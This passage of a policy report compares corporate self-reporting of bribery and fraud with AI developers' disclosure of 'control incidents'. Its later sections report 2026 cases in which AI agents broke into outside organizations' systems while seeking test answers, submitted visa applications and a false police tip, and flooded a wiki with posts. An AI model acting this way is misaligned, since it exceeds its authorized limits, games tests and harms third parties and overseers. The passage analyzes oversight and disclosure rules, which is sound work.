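| EPA Audit Policy | Employees | Yes, usually a civil one | The EPA, which has released records to researchers |
| Airline disclosure | Employees | Yes, usually a civil one | The FAA |
| Individual aviation reports | Others who saw the event | Often not | NASA, which then removes it |

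Every member of a cartel knows enough to convict the others, so each already has reason to fear being reported. When a company breaks the law alone, the authority has to create that threat itself, through inspections or payments to employees who report violations. Promising leniency only to the first company that reports doesn't have the same effect, because if a company is the only one that knows about a leak at its factory, no other company can report it first.

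Pilots need a much smaller reward for reporting near misses than companies need for reporting cartels. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude for a minute has usually gained nothing and has no victims to compensate, so protection from a fine or suspension may be enough. A company that reports a cartel has to repay its customers and may owe them years of profits, so with only the same protection it would still bear most of the cost of confessing.

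Confidentiality encourages people to report but makes it harder for outsiders to check what the authority does next. It is often justified for near misses, because the purpose is to learn from the event and the pilot's name adds little. It is harder to justify when a company reports a continuing danger. The passengers on Southwest's 1,451 flights could not have known that the airline had reported their planes as overdue for inspection, and the public found out a year later because two inspectors complained.

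## Evidence on why companies report and what they gain

Researchers estimate what companies gain from reporting by comparing those that reported with those that got caught. They leave out companies that kept quiet and were never caught, because there is no data on them. The two groups they compare also differ in ways that are hard to measure. A company that reports may have more honest managers or have committed a smaller crime, either of which could bring a lighter penalty even if the authorities gave no credit for reporting.

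### How much corporate crime comes to light

The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen makes it possible to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors looked for similar fraud at those companies. From December 2001 to the end of 2003, accounting misconduct was revealed about three times as often at 353 former Andersen clients as at 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that had begun before the scandal.

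Only about a third of such misconduct normally comes to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and the extra scrutiny exposed everything they had done. The first assumption looks sound, because Andersen's clients had done no worse than other companies on several measures of fraud before the scandal. The second is doubtful, but if some of their misconduct stayed hidden, the true share is below a third.

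In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposed the fraud in all reported cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part than investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to the facts or could earn money by doing so. A company deciding whether to report therefore has to consider the risk of exposure by its own staff at least as much as the risk of discovery by the SEC.

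Foreign bribery seems to stay hidden far more often than accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, collected all 143 bribery cases that the Justice Department and the SEC brought against listed companies from 1978 to May 2013. They estimated how many other companies had paid bribes from the traits of the companies in those cases, such as their size and how corrupt their markets were. In their main estimate, 22.9% of listed companies with foreign sales had run a bribery scheme at some point, and a company that paid bribes had a 6.4% chance of facing a case.

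The method finds hidden offenders by looking for companies that resemble known offenders. It correctly flagged 80% of the companies in a later set of bribery cases, but the authorities knew about those companies too. If companies that escape detection differ from those that are caught, perhaps because they are better at hiding payments, the estimate could be far from the true figure.

The 6.4% also includes cases that began with a company's own report. Koehler, in *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Continuity in a Transition Year*, estimates that these make up about half of corporate bribery cases in a given year. Of 1,000 companies that paid bribes, roughly 32 would report and face a case, 32 would get caught without reporting, and 936 would face no case. A company that kept quiet would therefore have about a 3% chance of getting caught. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different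 periods and some of the 936 may have reported and escaped without a case.

In a summary of their paper, Karpoff and colleagues describe the 6.4% as the chance of facing a case in any given year. If so, the chance over a five-year scheme would be about 28%, which would make staying silent riskier.

Even a 28% chance is too low to make reporting worthwhile in the earlier examples, so staying silent looks cheaper for the average company that pays bribes. The break-even chance was 42% for a company that could escape its whole fine by reporting, and about 63% under the Justice Department's current terms if a company that stayed silent could still earn the largest discount.

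Some companies report anyway, probably because their risk of getting caught is higher than average. A company whose sales director has just resigned in anger, for example, knows that its risk is much higher than 6.4%. If most reports come from companies like that, leniency goes largely to those that were more likely than most to get caught.

### Bribery can pay even for companies that get caught

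Karpoff and colleagues also estimated what a bribe is worth. They measured everything as a percentage of the company's market value. The average project was worth 3.25%, the bribe cost 0.58%, and getting caught cost 5.1%, including fines, legal fees and lost business. Before the company knows whether it will get caught, the project is worth

3.25 − 0.58 − (0.064 × 5.1) ≈ 2.35% of its market value.

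To bring this down to zero, the authorities would have to raise penalties 8.3 times or raise the chance of getting caught to 52.8%.

The cost of getting caught depends heavily on whether the company also lied to investors. Thirteen of the 143 cases included charges of financial fraud unrelated to the bribes. Those companies lost an average of 33.1% of their share value when the news came out, more than half of it because of damage to their reputation. The others lost an average of 2.6%, with negligible damage to their reputation. On average, companies that faced no fraud charges still gained 0.4% of their market value from the project after paying every penalty.

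These results weaken the case for corporate leniency in bribery cases. If the full penalty leaves bribery profitable, a discount makes it even more profitable. However, the figures end in 2013 and exclude the personal consequences for managers. Courts had sent 31 people in the sample to prison, for an average of 15.3 months.

### What cooperation earns at the SEC

Files (2012), in *SEC enforcement*, tested whether the SEC treats cooperative companies better. According to SEC Actions' *The Impact of Cooperation*, her sample was 1,249 companies that had corrected their published accounts. She counted a company as cooperating if it began an independent investigation and shared the findings with the SEC.

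Cooperating companies were more likely to face an SEC sanction, perhaps because their findings helped the agency build a case. But when the SEC did sanction them, they paid less. Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012) report in *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* that the earlier study put the average saving at $37.4 million, based on 127 companies.

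Hiring outside investigators may appear to increase the risk of SEC action more than it does, because boards are more likely to hire them when they suspect something serious, and the SEC is more likely to pursue serious cases. The study by Files adjusted for the severity of the accounting error, but a board may know more than the corrected accounts show.

Prompt disclosure had a clearer benefit. Files found that companies that told the public about misconduct soon after it ended were less likely to be sanctioned, and paid less if they were. Companies that put the news in the headline of a press release were more likely to be sanctioned, apparently because SEC staff noticed it.

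Files and two colleagues then looked at companies that the authorities themselves had credited with cooperating. Their 2012 draft covered 1,059 SEC and Justice Department cases over false accounts. Cooperation raised the predicted chance that the company would face charges from 75.7% to 87.5%, but cut the penalty by about 35%. Together, the two effects leave a cooperative company with an expected penalty of

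(0.875 × 0.65) ÷ 0.757 ≈ 0.75

times what it would otherwise pay. The company is more likely to face charges but still pays a quarter less on average.

The published version, *Regulator-Cited Cooperation Credit and Firm Value* (Files, Martin and Rasmussen, 2019), covers 1,162 cases and finds larger benefits. Companies that received credit paid $23.8 million less in penalties on average, a reduction of 49%. Their reputational losses, meaning the fall in share value beyond what other costs explain, were $756 million lower, or 70%. Self-reporting and remediation best explained which companies received credit.

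If the second figure is right, companies gain far more from winning back the trust of investors and customers than from a smaller fine. But cooperation may not be the cause of either benefit. A company that replaces dishonest managers may earn credit from the SEC and also keep its customers, who might have stayed even if it had told the SEC nothing. Regulators also describe a company's cooperation when they settle a case, and may sometimes cite it to justify a low penalty they accepted for other reasons.

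The sample could also make cooperation look less valuable than it is, because it leaves out any company that persuaded the authorities to bring no case against anyone. Files and colleagues cite an earlier study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin that reached a different result, finding no link between cooperation and the total penalties in a case, including those on individuals.

Files and colleagues found no association between cooperation credit and the outcomes of related private lawsuits, which should reassure companies that expect cooperation to help the people suing them.

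### Did the SEC's 2010 program change anything?

The SEC published new cooperation policies in 2010, so researchers can compare the periods before and after. In *On the SEC's 2010 Enforcement Cooperation Program*, Leone, Li and Liu (2020) studied companies that had corrected their reported income downward. They scored each company on four steps: investigating itself, telling the public promptly, doing so prominently, and replacing executives.

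| Period | Effect of one more point on the chance of an SEC case | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 4.2% higher | $2.04 million higher |
| 2011–2014 | 4.6% lower | $2.55 million lower |

On this evidence, the SEC punished cooperation for most of the decade after promising in the Seaboard report to reward it. Files had found lower penalties for cooperative companies in an overlapping period, but she defined cooperation more narrowly and measured penalties only among companies the SEC had already decided to sanction.

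After 2010, the SEC also began describing companies' cooperation in more detail, and its staff mentioned cooperation more than twice as often in speeches. Companies seem to have noticed which steps the SEC rewarded. They replaced executives more often, which now helped them. Independent investigations still counted against companies that didn't share the results, and companies began fewer of them. Leone, Li and Liu (2021), in *On the SEC's Enforcement Cooperation Program*, report some evidence that good-faith cooperation increased overall.

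The SEC's whistleblower rewards, which Congress created in the same year, may also explain the change in companies' behavior, because they gave companies more reason to fear that their own employees would report them. The rewards are a less convincing explanation for the change in how the SEC treated companies that cooperated.

A more specific offer may bring in reports faster. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* shows that the SEC noted cooperation by 76% of the public companies and subsidiaries it acted against in fiscal 2019, compared with an average of 51% over the previous nine years. Much of that year's caseload came from an initiative that invited investment advisers to report one common violation, failing to disclose conflicts of interest when choosing funds for clients. Settlements from the initiative made up 29% of those with a payment and averaged $3 million, compared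 with $21 million for the others. The violations were probably less serious than most, so the gap doesn't measure the reward for reporting.

### Which bribery cases began with a report

The Justice Department's Pilot Program gave outsiders their first clear view of how prosecutors treated companies that reported bribery. Rohlfsen (2017), a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, counted 18 corporate bribery cases that the department resolved in the program's first year.

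| | Reported | Did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 11 |
| Declinations | 5 | 0 |
| Had to hire a monitor | 0 | 9 |

The two companies that reported but got no declination received discounts of 50% and 30%. The one that received 30%, the medical-equipment maker Analogic, had at first held back some of the facts. Nine of the 11 companies that did not report got discounts of 25% or less.

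The gap is wide, but the cases differed in size. *Evaluating the FCPA Pilot Program* (Patel, 2017) lists the profits given up by the five companies that received declinations. Three gave up less than $700,000 each, HMT gave up $2.7 million, and Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment, gave up $11.8 million. General Cable, which reported but received no declination, gave up about $55 million. Prosecutors might have treated the smallest cases leniently even if the companies had not come forward.

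Rohlfsen also points out that the companies had apparently reported before the program began, so the program can't have prompted their reports. The results still show how prosecutors rewarded those reports.

The department published five declinations under the program in 2016 and two in 2017, for the gas supplier Linde and the engineering firm CDM Smith. Koehler counts nine corporate bribery cases at the department in 2017, including those two declinations. Of the other seven companies, only SBM Offshore had reported its own wrongdoing. Its case involved senior executives and 16 years of bribery.

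Including the SEC's cases, the two agencies took action against 13 companies that year. Koehler's account of how the cases began shows where the danger of exposure lay:

| How the case began | Companies |
|---|---|
| The company's own report | 4 |
| Foreign media or police | 4 |
| An SEC investigation | 2 |
| Breach of an earlier settlement | 2 |
| A civil lawsuit | 1 |

Reports are supposed to help the authorities pursue individuals. By the time Koehler wrote, the authorities had brought related charges against individuals in two of the four cases that began with a report and in two of the other nine. This fits the idea that reports help, but one more case either way would change the comparison. The longer record is poor, as about 80% of corporate bribery cases since 2006 had led to no Justice Department charges against the company's employees. In 2023 the two agencies again resolved 13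 corporate cases, according to *FCPA 2023 Year In Review*, and the SEC announced no bribery case against an individual for the third year in a row.

Penalties also depend on things that a company can't change by reporting. *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Choi and Davis, 2014) analyzed bribery cases resolved from 2004 to 2011. Penalties rose with the seriousness and extent of the bribery, as the law intends. But companies also paid more if they had a foreign parent, or if a foreign regulator was investigating them or had punished them.

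In 2017 foreign companies accounted for five of the 13 cases and about 90% of the money, and four of the five had not reported. Comparing the penalties of companies that reported with those of companies that did not could therefore make reporting look more valuable than it is, because part of the difference may come from nationality, the involvement of foreign regulators or the size of the bribes.

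### Other reasons for coming forward

Companies seldom explain why they reported, and leniency is only one possible reason. Johnson Controls reported itself to the authorities in June 2013, about a month after it received a second anonymous complaint. It may have hoped for leniency, but it also knew that someone inside the company was unhappy with how it had handled the matter.

Auditors can apply similar pressure. They rarely send a formal report to the SEC, and Dyck and colleagues did not find them to be a major source of fraud detection. But an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts can leave a company little choice but to disclose. The public record would then show a voluntary report but not the auditor's role.

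When a company is being acquired, the buyer's lawyers and accountants examine it, so more people learn of any crime. The buyer's managers also have no involvement of their own to hide. The Justice Department's separate leniency for buyers gives them one reason to report, but their main reason may be to find out what the purchase will cost them. The studies of SEC and bribery penalties do not isolate this motive.

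Foreign investigations may be an even stronger reason to report in bribery cases. A company that learns of a police raid on its agent in Brazil can expect the evidence to reach U.S. authorities, and may report before it does.

Reputation probably matters less in bribery cases than in accounting cases. Karpoff and colleagues found almost no reputational loss from bribery alone, so a company gains little by trying to limit that loss. A company with false accounts has much more to lose and, if it is listed, may have to correct the accounts anyway.

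Koehler argues, more cynically, that too many people earn money from bribery investigations for companies to stop reporting suddenly, whatever the government does. A law firm that recommends reporting can expect more work as a result. But lawyers also earn fees from investigations that companies never report, and Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on reporting, acknowledge that some clients choose not to report.

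Most of these explanations depend on the company expecting to be caught, and leniency works only when it does. In the first worked example, getting caught costs $130 million. Without leniency, reporting would cost just as much, so even a company with a 90% chance of getting caught would do better on average to wait. With the fine waived, reporting costs $55 million, and that company would do better to report. A company with a 6% chance of getting caught would do better to stay silent either way.

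### The 2025 pause as a test of fear

If companies report because they fear getting caught, they should report less when the government investigates less. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and ordered a review, after which prosecutors dropped the Cognizant case. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025) reports that the SEC brought a record low number of actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the second half of fiscal 2025, and that monetary settlements fell 45% for the year.

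Randall reported that the SEC noted cooperation by 53% of the defendants that settled public-company cases in fiscal 2026, close to the 51% average for fiscal 2010–2018. The similar rate is little evidence that weaker enforcement makes no difference, because most of those companies were probably already under investigation before enforcement weakened, and a company under investigation has good reason to cooperate even if others have stopped worrying.

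The number of settled cases is just as misleading, because cases take years. Files and colleagues put the average length of enforcement in accounting cases at 4.6 years. After the 2016 election, some commentators predicted the end of vigorous bribery enforcement. Koehler took the 13 cases of 2017, which brought in $1.13 billion, as proof that little had changed. They showed that the authorities were still finishing cases, but the companies that reported themselves had probably done so well before the election.

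The pause is also a poor test of whether fear of enforcement leads companies to report, because the reward for reporting changed soon after it began. In May 2025 the Justice Department replaced its presumption of a declination with a promise of one. If companies kept reporting at the same rate, that could be because fear doesn't matter or because the better offer offset the reduced fear. Companies also knew that the pause might end before the time limit for bringing charges ran out. By March 2026 the department was resolving bribery cases again, including with a declination for Balt, the first under its department-wide policy.

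More than 400 companies eventually disclosed payments totaling over $300 million under the SEC's program of the 1970s, according to Karpoff and colleagues. The threat of exposure was rising at the time, but the SEC was also offering informal leniency, so the episode doesn't show whether companies reported because they feared exposure or because they hoped for leniency.

A better test would count reports by the date companies made them, including those that led to no case. Published declinations could provide part of that count. Akamai received its declination about a year and a half after discovering its violations, and Johnson Controls waited three years after reporting. At that pace, companies that reported bribery in the first half of 2025 would start to appear in published declinations between late 2026 and 2028. If very few do, while reports of other corporate crimes hold steady, that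 would be good evidence that companies stopped reporting bribery because they no longer expected to get caught.

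## What AI developers must disclose, and what they have disclosed

Unlike a company that discovers it has paid a bribe, a developer that discovers its AI agent has overstepped its instructions may not have broken any law. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing websites or running software. A control incident is an event in which an agent, without instruction, breaks the limits its operator set on it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, disclosed a series of these incidents, often without a clear legal duty to do so.

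### When a developer has to report

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). State, European and securities rules cover some cases.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
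| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SEC rule for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Depends on the case |

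SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office publishes only anonymized summaries. The fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes much of its text from SB 53, but gives developers far less time to report.

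The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. A developer that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates until it has resolved the incident.

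The SEC's rule protects investors in the company whose systems are at risk. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a listed company, that company may have to disclose the break-in even though the developer has no such duty. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so it may soon have to follow the rule too.

More general laws can also apply. Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Merken and Scarcella add that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could pursue a developer that hid known dangers. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime, which gives developers a reason to be careful about recording what they knew.

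### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for a report. SB 53 recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
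- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face break-in was that kind of attack, but it fell far short of both thresholds, with no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

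Only the fourth category can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, and it may not want to conclude that either happened.

With a high threshold, California avoids sorting through thousands of trivial reports, but it will also hear about few of the smaller failures that might warn of a larger one.

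### What protects an employee who speaks up

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them each month what the company is doing about their report.

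SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who sees a worrying log may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. If an incident is too small for SB 53 and breaks no other law, an employee who reports it could have little protection under either law. Going to a journalist is riskier still, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

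New York's general whistleblower law also covers some dangers to public health and safety, and the EU has extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. None of these laws offers a reward, so an employee who gives up a well-paid job to report a control incident usually can't expect a payment like those the SEC offers for tips about securities fraud.

### Hugging Face and the search for similar incidents

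Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face made the break-in public in a blog post on July 16, 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. The models had left a controlled testing environment and were trying to obtain the answers to a test.

OpenAI disclosed who was responsible for the incident but said little about how it had happened. At a press event on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions and said the company was still investigating. After other AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report once it had finished a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report on August 26, five weeks after its first statement. OpenAI quarantined the model at the center of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to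 a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records for similar cases. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems (*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*).

On August 4, a tester rather than the developer disclosed another case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organizations during one of its cybersecurity tests, according to an August 10 letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar.

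In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and said it had notified everyone affected. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for one of Anthropic's models to review, and the company found no further cases as serious as these four.

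Anthropic's search is evidence that developers sometimes look for problems without a legal duty to. Anthropic had some reason to expect exposure anyway, since the organizations whose systems its models had entered might have found traces in their own records. But it could have stopped at July's three cases, and the January break-in might then have stayed hidden.

A company that searches harder finds more to disclose and faces more questions about what it missed. The second letter from Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, a security firm, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. These are reasonable questions for Congress, but a developer that had never searched would not have had to answer them.

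### The wiki incident and OpenAI's framework

OpenAI did not disclose another incident until outsiders found it. Its agents had written to outside websites, including DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published the findings on September 4.

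The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

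OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident. The Next Web points out that OpenAI signed the EU code, but that the code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts is neither. The posts also appear to be well below California's reporting threshold. Many people would probably still want to know that a company's agents had written thousands of posts on someone else's website.

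If OpenAI had been reporting bribery, its September 5 statement would have earned no credit as a voluntary report, because the researchers had already published. People outside the developer can expose a control incident, as the researchers did, because an agent's actions on the open internet can leave traces that strangers can read. A bribe hidden in a company's accounts is harder for outsiders to find.

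On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains which cases of misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developer intended) the company will report, how it will decide, and what each report will contain. With it, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior that it had observed in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a process for raising safety issues internally. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers critical safety incidents, the term California uses, and includes a section on reporting them to outsiders.

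The six reports were an improvement on the silence about the wiki. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what falls within it. Outsiders can't tell what share of the incidents known to the company will become public. The timing also suggests that exposure influenced OpenAI, since it promised the framework one day after the researchers published and delivered it eleven days later.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

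In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had submitted forms on real government websites. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but sent applications through the State Department's live website instead. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

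Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on July 18 while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

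CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, before it published anything. Anthropic told the State Department the next day. On October 9 it contacted the White House task force on AI and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It leaves out the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

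| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January | August or early September | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police. If the incident had been serious enough for either state's law to apply, those nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

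A shorter deadline would therefore have helped only a little. Even if Anthropic had told the police within an hour of finding the tip, more than ten weeks would have passed since it arrived. Like lawyers' reporting duties, a deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to look sooner.

The harm in these cases was small, but that was partly luck. The police website's spam filter stopped the tip. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time on a witness who didn't exist.

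### The White House demands immediate disclosure

The White House responded on the day Anthropic published, through its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. The task force said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place to prevent a repeat. It called these steps "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

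These are much the same three things that the Justice Department asks of a company that has committed a crime: report, cooperate and remediate. But the task force offered nothing in return, named no penalty for refusing, and cited no statute that requires disclosure. It did mention a memorandum that AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

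Developers still have practical reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the FTC, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. But the task force doesn't define "incident", so a cautious company might report every odd test result while another reports almost nothing.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It assigned Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

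### The October guidance on control incidents

Three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published the definition the next day in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

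Under the guidance, an event is a control incident if an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. The policies can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

The guidance also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. If a hacker tricks an agent into stealing data, the theft is not primarily a control incident, because the hacker gave the instruction. If an agent makes an unauthorized payment on its own initiative, that can be a control incident even though nobody hacked anything.

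A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's attempt to reach an outside website might qualify if a filter blocked it. As in aviation, reports of near misses could reveal a weakness before it causes harm.

This definition covers much more than California's. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications look much like a control incident. The posts on the German wiki probably count too, because the guidance's examples include unauthorized communication with outsiders. The police tip is less clear. Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, but a ban on inventing evidence in a murder case is surely an implicit policy, so the main question is whether a single message that went to spam was "significant".

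Under the guidance, developers should agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity, keep evidence of what their agents did, and fix their controls before restarting the agents. They should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, which could have helped someone who noticed thousands of strange posts on a wiki. The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

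The most detailed federal description of what to disclose came a week after the task force called disclosure mandatory, but all ten of its practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). California can fine a developer for failing to report, but only for incidents much worse than any of those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The federal definition covers most of those incidents but carries no penalty.

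Hoefer also points out that a useful report can hurt the company that writes it. A candid account of what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short would help other developers prevent the next incident, but it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. An AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. This legal risk is the main reason some researchers propose a safe harbor for developers that report.

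The government is still working out how developers should share information about incidents. On November 2, NIST published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as future work, along with clearer rules on who is responsible when one company develops a model and another puts it to use.

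## Whether cooperation credit would work for AI developers

A company that reports a bribe gives up a secret in exchange for relief from punishment. The exchange works only if the punishment is serious, the company thinks it might get caught, the law defines the offense clearly, and the company trusts the promise of leniency. In the US, AI developers mostly face small fines for a narrow set of incidents, so the authorities can offer them little leniency in return for reporting.

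### When an agent's break-in is a crime

A declination benefits a company only if prosecutors could have charged it. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Even its provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. A company normally acquires criminal intent through an employee, and an AI agent is not an employee.

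Suppose an agent breaks into another company's servers during a test. If an employee told it to, the employee has committed a crime and the developer is probably liable too. The Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) would then apply as it does to any other corporate crime. But this wouldn't be a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction.

If nobody at the developer knew about the break-in until the test was over, it is hard to say who intended it. Prosecutors would probably have no charge to decline, so the developer would gain nothing under the CEP by reporting.

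The CEP could matter in cases between these two. An engineer might see in the logs that agents are entering outside systems and let the test continue because the results are useful. Prosecutors could argue that the access was intentional from that point on. The developer might then want a declination, but it could have avoided most of the legal risk by stopping the agents as soon as it found out, whether or not it told anyone.

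A company can commit a crime by hiding an incident even if it did nothing criminal in the incident itself. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company's data security. Uber was a victim of the theft, but its staff concealed it from the FTC. In 2022 Uber signed a non-prosecution agreement over the concealment, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction. A developer that misled a federal investigation into a control incident could face similar charges.

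Lawmakers can also make it an offense not to report, as California and New York do for critical safety incidents. Prosecutors then don't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in, but the law has to define which events a developer must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examined nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what counts as an AI "incident." The federal guidance of October 2026 now defines a control incident, but complying with it is voluntary.

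Agreeing on a definition can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank.

### Why forgiving a $1 million fine isn't enough

A discount can't be worth more than the penalty it reduces. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that California's law covers. If it reports the incident, it will pay $20 million to settle lawsuits and lose $10 million in business from customers who no longer trust it. If it stays silent and gets caught, it will lose the same $30 million and pay a $1 million fine.

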